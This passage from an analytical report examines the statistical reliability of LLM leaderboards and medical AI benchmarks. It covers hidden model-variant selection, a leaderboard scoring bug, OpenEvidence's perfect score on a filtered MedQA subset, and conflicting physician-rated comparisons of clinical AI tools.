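where $F$ is luck that all the variants share and $\varepsilon_v$ is luck specific to one of them. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which variant wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the second part inflates the maximum. For 27 variants the expected inflation is therefore $2.00s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. That comes to $1.33s$ at a correlation of 0.56 and $0.63s$ at 0.9, and it vanishes when the variants' errors are identical.

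Arena's variants get little of this protection because each one collects its own votes. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used public Arena data to estimate the correlation for five pairs of models from the same provider and found values close to zero.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

An outsider can't correct a score for hidden selection without knowing how many variants the provider tested and how closely they correlate. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

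They start from $z$, the lead over a rival divided by the lead's standard error. If the provider tested only one model, a lead has statistical support at the usual 5% level when $z$ is above 1.645. With $k$ variants, the best of them has more chances to get lucky. The worst case, short of a real advantage, is that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best one still leads by $z$ or more is then

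$$p_k(z) = \mathbb{E}_H\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\,\right], \qquad r = 1 - \frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation between the scores of two variants, $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's, and $r$ is the resulting correlation between two variants' leads. $H$ is the luck that the leads share. For a given $H$, the normal distribution function $\Phi$ gives the chance that one variant's lead stays below $z$. Raising it to the power $k$ gives the chance that all $k$ leads do, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one reaches $z$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_H$ means averaging over all values of $H$.

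The sensitivity curve is the largest $k$ that keeps this probability at or below 5%:

$$\bar{k}(\rho_w) = \max\{k : p_k(z) \le 0.05\}$$

It is a curve because nobody outside the company knows $\rho_w$, so the answer has to be given for a range of assumptions. Yang and Chen applied it to the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely available models by their average score on six benchmarks. Its host was Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes such models. For the model in first place, $z$ was 2.61:

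| Assumed minimum correlation between variants | Hidden variants the lead survives | After allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

If the developer had tested 27 variants, the lead would hold up only if the variants were very similar. There is no evidence that it tested that many. The number comes from Meta's tests on Arena, and Yang and Chen use it only as a reference point.

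Yang and Chen checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked directly above one from another provider. Even before any correction for selection, 391 of these leads had no statistical support. The median $z$ was 0.17, about a tenth of what the test requires. This result is much worse than Kotawala's for the top ten on MMLU-Pro, probably because the Open LLM Leaderboard has hundreds of similar models. A buyer would have been wrong to prefer a model because it ranked one place higher on this leaderboard.

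Hidden selection matters more for the few leads that pass the first test. The third-placed model's lead, with a $z$ of 1.81, is no longer supported if that model was the best of even three variants. In the public Arena data, the gap between first and second place had a $z$ of 2.47, which passes the ordinary test but fails if the leader was the best of 27 variants. Both models came from the same provider, so their order mattered little. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten with a $z$ of only 1.0, too low to support its lead over the next model even if Meta had tested no other variants.

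The method assumes that the leads follow a normal distribution, which seems safe for benchmarks of this size, and that the rival is fixed in advance. The correlation must be the minimum across all pairs of variants, because one unusual variant in a family of near-copies still gives the provider an extra chance. The provider must also have settled on its variants before seeing any results. This is probably the least realistic assumption, since a provider that tests privately can use the feedback to build its next variant, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

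The measured correlation depends on how it is calculated. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one small model and compared them on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 items and a mathematics test with 1,319. Pooling all the items gave a correlation of about 0.90. Averaging the two scores equally, as a leaderboard might, gave only 0.46, because most of the noise in that average comes from the shorter test, where the versions disagreed more. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. The same lead could therefore pass or fail an audit depending on which calculation the auditor used.

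### The rescoring of 3,751 models

A simpler problem was that the scorer for the Open LLM Leaderboard's second edition marked correct answers as wrong. One of the leaderboard's tests, MATH-Hard, consists of 1,324 difficult school and university mathematics problems. Models had to end each reply with a sentence in a fixed format that contained the answer. A program then extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key.

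Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at all three steps. A model that put its final answer in a box, as mathematicians often do, got no credit because the program searched for the set sentence. The program couldn't read "100%" or many intervals and matrices. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the program with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models that developers had submitted. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. The ranking changed because the gains were uneven: the errors had depended on how a model wrote its answers. Scores almost tripled for DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, and more than doubled for Alibaba's Qwen models. On the algebra and prealgebra sections, a few models gained nearly 90 points.

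The top 20 for mathematics changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models moving to the front. In the overall ranking, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more. Before the change, a buyer choosing a model for mathematics would have relied on an incorrect ranking, and looking only at the overall winner would not have revealed the problem.

The old rule was bad for a score that people read as mathematical ability, as Hugging Face acknowledged. The scorer measured a different construct from the one on the label. The rule would make sense for users who need a model to follow formatting instructions exactly, because for them a missing sentence is a real failure.

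Hugging Face found the fault because Qwen's scores were far below those its developers had reported, and because users complained. The fix changed three lines of code. Developers have much less reason to complain about scores that are too high than about scores that are too low, so complaints are a poor way to catch errors that raise scores. The announcement gives no error rate for Math-Verify, and one of its examples shows the new program reading an answer of 41 as 4. This is probably a typo in the table, but a second checker should look into such discrepancies.

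### Risk documentation among high-ranked models

A leaderboard can also affect what developers document. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 789 models from the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only 8.7% had a model card with a completed section on risks, biases and limitations, not counting placeholder text.

More accurate models were less likely to have a section documenting risks. A one-standard-deviation increase in average benchmark accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having one, after controlling for factors such as the model's size, the developer's team and the number of leaderboard submissions. For a model with an 8.7% chance of having the section, that would mean a chance of about 4.3%.

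This correlation doesn't show that competing for rank made anyone less careful. Developers who enjoy tuning models for a leaderboard may simply not write much documentation. The sample is also small for a regression with 24 predictors, since 8.7% of 789 is about 69 models. It includes only models with public training data and a known size, which leaves out most of the leaderboard's 7,173 complete entries. In a wider group of about 7,100 models, most of which never entered the leaderboard, those that reported any evaluation had roughly two and a half times the odds of documenting risks. So if there is a conflict between testing models and disclosing their limits, it is more likely to come from competing for a high score than from evaluation itself.

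## OpenEvidence's perfect score on a medical exam benchmark

A company that runs a fixed benchmark itself can choose which questions count, much as providers on Chatbot Arena could choose which of their models to enter. In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its model Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The score was based on 660 questions, but the MedQA test set has 1,273. There are good reasons to leave some questions out, but it is much harder to show that those reasons justify excluding almost half the test.

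### The MedQA test set

For *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), Jin, Pan and colleagues collected questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US. The 1,273 test questions are a random tenth of these.

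Most items describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a cause. In one, a 27-year-old man has had three days of pain when urinating and recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing. The correct option is the bacterium that causes chlamydia, and the others are the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis, and the disease lupus.

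In 2020, the best system Jin and colleagues tested got 36.7% of the English questions right (guessing would get 25%). Leading models now get nearly all of them right. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *MedQA* leaderboard because scores have saturated. In April 2026, its top three scores were between 96.37% and 96.52%, and the leader was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The test has probably stopped measuring progress, since a model that old still comes first.

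MedQA is also highly exposed to contamination. Jin and colleagues took its questions from real and mock exams that anyone could read online, then published them with the answers. To stay within copyright law, they deleted one wrong option from each question at random, which makes the correct answers slightly easier to guess.

### OpenEvidence's earlier exam scores

OpenEvidence used to have doubts about MedQA. In a 2023 post announcing a score above 90% on the USMLE, the company called the benchmark "scraped practice USMLE questions" and wrote that its relation to the real exam needed further analysis. It used the official sample exam instead, left out questions with images, and reported how many remained from each part (325 in all). It also disclosed correcting a recording error in another team's spreadsheet.

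That is a decent record of which questions counted, but the company was less careful in its comparisons with rivals. It opened the post by claiming 31% fewer errors than Google's Med-PaLM 2, then explained further down that it couldn't compare the two directly because Google had only reported results on MedQA.

In August 2025 OpenEvidence (2025) announced a score of 100% on the USMLE. In its press release, the company linked to an AI-written explanation of every answer on "an official" exam, but didn't give the number of questions or say whether it had again left out images. If it used the sample exam, "100% on the USMLE" overstates the result, since candidates sit a different set of questions.

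According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, Nadler, the company's founder, said GPT-5 scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own evaluation. That would be about ten errors on 325 questions. He also agreed that an exam score isn't the best way to judge OpenEvidence in a clinical context. Exam scores are still useful for marketing, and earlier that year a competitor, Pathway, had advertised a score of 96% and a lead over several systems, including OpenEvidence's.

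### How 1,273 questions became 660

TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* confirms the count of 660 questions but doesn't mention that the full test set has nearly twice as many. The most detailed account of how OpenEvidence arrived at 660 is machine-written, so the steps are less certain than the total. By that account, OpenEvidence first excluded questions with missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. Company physicians then reviewed again every question that any of the tested models had missed, and dropped those they found faulty. In all, OpenEvidence removed 613 questions, or 48% of the full set.

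The case for some cleaning of the benchmark is strong. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers had at least three US physicians answer each of the 1,273 questions and judge its answer key. Even when they required a unanimous vote to reject a question, about 3.8% lacked information such as a figure or a lab result, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% had more than one correct answer.

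If 2.9% of the answers in MedQA's key are wrong, a model that gave the medically correct answer every time would lose points on about 37 questions. A score of 100% on the uncleaned test would therefore be suspicious, because it would suggest that the model had memorised the key, including its mistakes. MedQA isn't the only benchmark with this problem. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that a substantial share of the reference answers in another widely used clinical benchmark were clinically wrong, and that such errors can materially distort both the evaluation and the training of models.

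But the Google physicians rejected far fewer questions than OpenEvidence did:

| Filter | Share removed | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, unanimous vote | at most 7.4% | about 94 |
| Google, majority vote | up to 20.9% | about 266 |
| OpenEvidence | 48.2% | 613 |

The score of Google's own model rose from 91.1% on all the questions to 91.8% under the first filter and 92.9% under the second. A stricter filter could explain some of the remaining difference. If one physician's doubt is enough to drop a question, many sound questions will be dropped too. This mostly makes the score less precise, which would be defensible as long as the choice of questions didn't depend on how the models answered, but in OpenEvidence's second review it did.

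### What the second review could not catch

In the second review, the outcome for each question depended on whether its answer key was correct and whether all the models had matched that key.

| | Every model matched the key | At least one model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Key is right | Question stays, and every model earns the point | Physicians review it; the error stands if they judge correctly |
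| Key is wrong | Question stays without a second look, and every model earns a point it shouldn't | Physicians review it and can remove it |

The problem is in the bottom left. If the first screen missed a wrong answer key and all the models agreed with it, nobody checked it again. The models could all give the same wrong answer because they may well have trained on the same web pages, which contain the key.

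The review could also only remove errors, not add them, because at least one model had missed each removed question. Reviewing every model's misses is fairer than reviewing only Darwin's, but the reviewers worked for the company that stood to gain from a perfect score, and it isn't clear whether they knew which model had missed which question.

The most useful missing number is how many of Darwin's errors the second review removed. If it removed none, the review did not affect the perfect score. If it removed 20, Darwin had answered 660 of at least 680 questions correctly before the review, or about 97%, and its score would not have been perfect without it.

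Scores on the unfiltered test roughly show the combined effect of both filters. A model that scores 96.5% misses about 44 of the 1,273 questions. If OpenEvidence had removed questions without regard to difficulty, about 23 of those misses would remain among the 660 questions left. The three rivals OpenEvidence tested missed between two and six. The comparison is loose because these rivals are newer than the models at the top of the Vals AI table, which was also set up to look for bias. It still suggests that the filters removed most of the questions on which good models disagree with the answer key. The filters should remove those questions if they were faulty, but the result would look the same if some were merely hard.

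According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenEvidence describes MedQA as a fully independent benchmark. The original questions fit that description, but the set of 660 doesn't if the company's own physicians helped decide which questions to keep.

A better review would have mixed the missed questions with a random sample of those that every model got right, and had outside physicians check both without knowing which were which. If they found no faults in 100 questions that every model got right, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of such questions were faulty.

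### What 660 correct answers can establish

Zero errors in 660 questions doesn't mean an error rate of zero. The 95% upper bound is the error rate $p$ at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^{660} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0045$$

So Darwin's true error rate could be as high as 0.45%, or about one question in 220. This limit applies only to questions like the 660, and only if the company didn't choose them by looking at Darwin's answers, which the second review makes doubtful. On the full test set, the 660 correct answers guarantee a score of only 51.8% (660 out of 1,273). Darwin's score is surely far higher, probably close to those of the other leading models.

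The comparison with rivals depends on very few questions. TechTarget reports the rivals' scores as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of errors. Because all the models answered the same questions, an exact paired test can ignore every question that both models got right. If Darwin and a rival were equally good, each would be equally likely to have missed any question that only one of them missed. The chance that the same model made all $n$ such errors would then be $2 \times (1/2)^n$.

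| Rival | Reported score | Errors in 660 | p-value against Darwin | After allowing for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Only the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol passes the usual 5% threshold, and it no longer does after correcting for OpenEvidence's three comparisons. (The last column applies a simple and rather strict correction, multiplying each p-value by three, up to a maximum of 1.) The lead over Claude Fable 5 is two questions. By the formula Kotawala uses, confirming a gap that small would take about 2,600 questions, twice as many as in the whole test set.

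These p-values are also fragile. If the physicians had kept one more question, one that Darwin missed and GPT-5.6 Sol got right, the score would no longer be perfect and the p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.125 before any correction.

The published accounts don't give the number of runs either. If a model had a 0.3% chance of missing any given question, which is Claude Fable 5's error rate here, it would get all 660 right on about 13% of its runs. In ten runs, it would have a 77% chance of at least one perfect score. The real chance is lower, since models tend to miss the same questions each time. There is no evidence that OpenEvidence picked its best run, but readers can't rule that out without knowing how many runs there were.

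None of this makes Darwin a weak model. It is evidently very good at these questions, and so are its rivals.

### The model with the score and the models in use

OpenEvidence limits Darwin to institutional partners, research collaborators and academic researchers because, it says, a model this capable in virology and genetics could help someone develop a biological weapon. Clinicians get Osler by default. They can also choose Sackett, which takes about 30 seconds and is more likely to ask for more details, or Snow, which spends about five minutes searching the literature and writing a report.

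OpenEvidence published scores only for Darwin, according to *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models* (van Weelie, 2026), a consultancy's blog post from the day after the launch. No MedQA score for Osler, Sackett or Snow seems to have appeared since. Osler has five seconds to answer and might well do worse than Darwin, though the difference could be small on a test this easy. The company plans to pass Darwin's abilities on to the other three models as it validates the safeguards. Until it does, and tests them again, Darwin's score isn't evidence about the product a doctor uses during an appointment.

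News coverage made it easy to confuse the model that earned the perfect score with the free ones. Five days after the launch, hospital managers could read about the result in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review. The article's one-sentence summary mentions both the perfect score and the three models that are free to US clinicians. The summary is accurate, but a manager reading quickly could think that the free models had earned the score.

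OpenEvidence also reported that Darwin beat the same three rivals on three other benchmarks. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA (a harder set of medical questions), 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM (which tests the safety of clinical advice). These benchmarks leave more room to tell models apart than MedQA does, but neither TechTarget nor van Weelie gives the rivals' scores. They also don't mention whether the company used every item or a subset, which is the first thing to check after the MedQA result.

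OpenEvidence itself cautioned that all four benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to aid their own judgement. Its blog post named a better standard, the evaluation in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). That blinded evaluation used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had put to OpenEvidence, which makes it much closer to what a hospital needs to know. But it dates from June 2026, more than two months before OpenEvidence released Osler, so it can't substitute for a test of the current default.

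### What an outsider can check

Van Weelie reports that OpenEvidence said it would publish Darwin's MedQA answers with an explanation for each. This is more than most companies offer with a benchmark score, and it would let others check part of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The original questions and key | Yes, both are public |
| Whether Darwin's published answers are medically right | Yes, a physician can read them and the explanations |
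| Which 613 questions are missing | Yes, if the published answers cover all 660, by comparing them with the full set |
| Why each question went, and who decided | Not from the answers alone |
| Whether Darwin reproduces its answers | Only with access to Darwin |
| The rivals' scores | Partly, by running those models again, though the original settings may differ |
| Whether Darwin saw the questions in training | Not without its training data, although rewording the questions would give a clue |

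Nobody appears to have published an independent re-analysis. Van Weelie found none, but he was writing a day after the launch. A researcher could do a useful one without OpenEvidence's cooperation by running the three rivals on all 1,273 questions and comparing their errors on the 660 with those on the 613. Outside physicians could then judge a sample of the excluded questions without seeing any model's answer. The filter would look reasonable if they found most of those questions faulty, however many it removed, but if most were sound, the 100% would be a score on an easier test than MedQA.

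## Three medical evaluations that reach different rankings

Three months before OpenEvidence advertised its perfect MedQA score, a study in *Nature Medicine* ranked the company's product below general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By the end of June 2026, another group of researchers had ranked it above them. In July, the safety benchmark NOHARM ranked OpenEvidence and three other specialised medical tools above every general model in its main comparison. A hospital that read only one of these results could have firmly concluded which kind of system to buy, without knowing that another study contradicted it.

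### The NYU comparison

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a similar tool from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches medical sources and a language model writes an answer from the results. The researchers compared them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with search tools switched on.

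EMARKETER reports that on 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The other two general models also beat both specialised tools. The second test used 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, in which the tested system writes the next reply. The third used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during their work.

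| System | HealthBench | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

Twelve US physicians scored the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, giving 1,800 sets of ratings across six systems. The extra system, Google's AI Overview, is the free summary that appears in ordinary search results. It did about as well as the specialised tools. The only statistically significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three, so the order within each group means little.

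The physicians agreed much more about the systems than about individual answers. All 12 ranked the general models above the specialised tools. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on a ranking and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.651. But Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on individual scores after allowing for chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. The NYU team calls this level of agreement fair and points out that 89–95% of ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other. That isn't hard to achieve on a four-point scale when the averages are above 3. The ratings are decent evidence of which group these physicians preferred on average, but a poor basis for judging any particular answer.

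UpToDate also refused to answer 19% of the questions, which might explain its last place. If every refusal earned the minimum score of 1, its other answers would average $(3.17 - 0.19)/0.81$, or about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. Some hospitals might want a tool that declines when it lacks a good source, while others would find it useless if it declined a fifth of their questions. Both groups would need to see the refusals separately from the average.

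The study found no significant differences between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. With 100 questions, though, it could easily have missed a serious error that occurs once in 50 answers.

### What the referees changed

The first version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), was considerably weaker. It used only MedQA and HealthBench, and no physicians rated the answers. OpenAI had built HealthBench, its GPT-4.1 was the only judge, and its GPT-5 ranked first.

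*Nature Medicine* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the judge and the winning model, which could favour that model even if it had never seen the questions. Another noted that everyone who wrote the HealthBench paper worked at OpenAI, and that the paper gave little detail on how the company had developed the conversations. The journal's editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians and a solution to the contamination problem.

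The NYU team responded by adding the 100 real questions, which had never been public. It also replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduced OpenAI's influence, but the new judges were the same three general models that the study was ranking against the specialised tools.

Under the new scoring, OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3% to 62.6% and UpToDate's fell from 75.2% to 61.3%, which reversed their order. The answers were apparently the same, since the team had collected them in September and November 2025 and the two tools' MedQA scores didn't change. So a change of judge, perhaps along with other scoring changes, lowered the published scores by 12 to 14 points. The specialised tools still trailed OpenAI's model, and OpenEvidence's gap grew from about 23 points to 25, although the later version also tested a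 newer GPT.

For MedQA and HealthBench, the final paper also compared general models from February 2026 with answers that the specialised tools had given three to five months earlier. In the first version, where the time gap was smaller, Claude Sonnet 4.5's MedQA score of 91.4% was statistically indistinguishable from OpenEvidence's 89.6%, but all three general models were already well ahead on HealthBench. The team queried the specialised tools again in February for the real questions, so the time gap doesn't affect the physicians' ratings.

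The team also dropped its statistical comparison of specialised tools and general models as groups, because two tools and three models were too few. In the second round of review, a referee argued that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement, and the authors agreed. That seems the right reading, and it means the paper's strongest evidence comes from 100 questions at one hospital system.

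### Objections from OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer

OpenEvidence's main scientific objection was contamination. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, quotes OpenEvidence's chief executive, Nadler, as saying that the general models had the test answers in their training data and that his company had chosen not to use those answers. Outsiders can't verify his claim about OpenEvidence. His claim about the general models is plausible for MedQA and HealthBench, which are public, but it can't explain the ratings on NYU's private questions. Nadler also said that OpenEvidence would refuse researchers access for multiple-choice benchmarks, but less than two months later the company was advertising a score on one.

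The second objection was that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reproduces OpenEvidence's example of an answer that scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. One example can't show how common this is, but the first version of the NYU study gives the objection some support. In its grouped analysis, the general models were significantly better at completeness, communication quality and awareness of context, but not at accuracy. Completeness isn't just a matter of style, however, because missing advice can hurt a patient.

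Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer's health division, made the related complaint that AI judges tend to give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. The company had a reason to criticise the test, since its product came last, but it had already called current benchmarks inadequate in May 2026, before the paper appeared, and proposed its own evaluation framework (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). That framework has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's benchmark, because the vendor is testing its own product.

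Both companies also criticised the set of real questions. Wolters Kluwer called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and OpenEvidence said the researchers hadn't been open about how they chose it. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers sampled 100 anonymised queries from NYU's system. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that they published the scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. Without the full set, nobody else can check whether the questions favour one type of product.

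OpenEvidence's most serious allegation, made on X and unverified, is that the NYU authors asked for access to its API (which lets other programs send it questions) to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. The company demanded a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and NYU required. The authors first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but without the date of the alleged request, this doesn't show whether the refusal led to the paper.

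The first version disclosed that Oermann consulted for Google, whose Gemini model later came first on MedQA and on the real questions. Nothing suggests that the consulting influenced the physicians, who didn't know which answers were Gemini's.

### A rematch with questions from OpenEvidence's users

Palmer reports that three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, and that it began emailing physicians the next day. That schedule would have left little time to scrutinise the design.

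Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence. They agreed on the data-collection plan with the company, wrote the statistical plan themselves, and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence supplied the 620 main questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers also included 187 questions from HealthBench.

Physicians saw two unnamed answers to a question in their own specialty and said which was better on each of five dimensions. The main measure was the win difference:

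$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

It runs from −100% (always worse) to +100% (always better), and ties count for neither side. These were the results for accuracy, in percentage points:

| System | Questions from OpenEvidence users | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
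| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

OpenEvidence had the only clearly positive results on all five dimensions. Its lead was largest for the quality of its sources, at 38.8 points.

These figures warrant caution because only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed (1.2%) completed the survey, and about half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. Familiarity may have increased the company's lead on accuracy, which was 33.8 points among users but still a clear 22.6 points among non-users.

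Answer length mattered more for GPT-5.5. It gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy result was −23.2 in those cases but +2.1 when its answer was longer. Its last place may therefore be partly a penalty for brevity. OpenEvidence still led when its answer was shorter.

Agreement between physicians was again modest. Weighted kappa, another measure that accounts for chance agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues describe most of these values as moderate to high, which overstates the agreement.

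### How NOHARM counts harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) examines how often a system's advice could seriously injure a patient if a doctor followed it unchanged. Its 100 cases, in ten specialties, come from written consultations at Stanford Health Care in which primary care doctors asked specialists about real patients, with details altered to protect the patients' privacy. Another 1,000 items vary these cases in ways that shouldn't affect the right advice.

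For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor could plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending the action is a harm of commission. Errors are more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

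The overall score combines precision (how much of the advice was appropriate) with recall (how much of the appropriate advice the system gave):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for four actions, and omitting one would be severe, one moderate and two mild, for a total weight of 34. A system that misses only the two mild actions has a recall of 32/34, or 94%, while one that misses only the severe action has a recall of 10/34, or 29%. A checklist that counts every action equally would score the second system higher, because it covered three of the four actions and the first covered two.

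The July 2026 version tested four specialised tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health, against 20 general models. Palmer reports that the specialised tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases and the general models in 8.9–24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The differences among the specialised tools were not statistically significant.

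The first version, from December 2025, didn't show this lead. PPC Land reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and AMBOSS's tool made 11.9.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. NOHARM therefore measures how safe a system would be if doctors treated its answer as a complete plan, which many wouldn't do. A tool that gives short, correct answers to narrow questions could score badly on NOHARM and still be useful.

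The grader, built from two of Google's Gemini models, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). A version that used Claude for the final check did equally well. Some NOHARM researchers consult for Google, but the choice of grader gave Google's models no obvious advantage, since all four specialised tools finished ahead of them.

The companies used the July result in their advertising, although it could not distinguish between their tools. Mullie (2026) announced a win for his employer, Doximity, in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*. AMBOSS (2026) claimed that its tool was the most accurate and complete. OpenEvidence promoted a different part of the study, in which physicians could choose any tool and picked its product most often. Each company could cite a number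 from the study, but a hospital that read all three announcements still could not have told which tool was safest.

### MedHELM and its jury of language models

MedHELM, a framework that Bedi, Cui and colleagues published in 2025, covers far more of what hospitals do. Its developers worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks in five categories: clinical decision support, writing notes, communicating with patients, assisting research, and administration. They chose or built 35 benchmarks to cover the list. Models are compared in pairs on these benchmarks, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which it scores higher.

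In the 2025 comparison of nine general models, DeepSeek R1 came first with a win rate of 66%, and OpenAI's o3-mini had 64%. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so buyers can no longer rely on the ranking. The comparison also can't settle the argument between NYU and OpenEvidence, because it included no specialised clinical products. Its more lasting finding is that models did better at writing notes and communicating with patients than at administrative work.

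MedHELM uses a jury of language models to score open-ended answers. The jury's agreement with clinicians, measured by an intraclass correlation in which 1 is perfect, was 0.47, while clinicians' average agreement with each other was 0.43. This is a reasonable argument for using the jury in place of a single clinician, but both numbers are low, so the jury may still be unreliable at ranking models whose scores are close.

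Feng and colleagues got a much worse result when they asked three general models to repeat their physicians' comparisons. The average correlation between the combined AI jury's rankings and the physicians' was −0.067, which is essentially no agreement. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. With only four systems to rank, one or two swaps can change the correlation a lot. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but were unreliable about the rest of the order.

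### Why the orders differ

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues | NOHARM | MedHELM (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | MedQA, HealthBench, users of NYU's GPT | OpenEvidence users, HealthBench | Consultations at Stanford | 35 benchmarks |
| Scorer | 12 physicians; answer key; AI panel | 149 physicians comparing pairs | AI grader with physicians' ratings | Answer keys, programs and an AI jury |
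| Access to specialised tools | Browser | API | API | None tested |
| Leader | Gemini or GPT, depending on the test | OpenEvidence | Four specialised tools, tied | DeepSeek R1 |

The questions are a likely reason the rankings differ. NYU's questions came from people using GPT, and the rematch's came from people using OpenEvidence. In both cases, the type of product those people were using won. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions, while the rematch's questions were far longer. Doctors may well have learned which questions each tool handles well and asked the others elsewhere.

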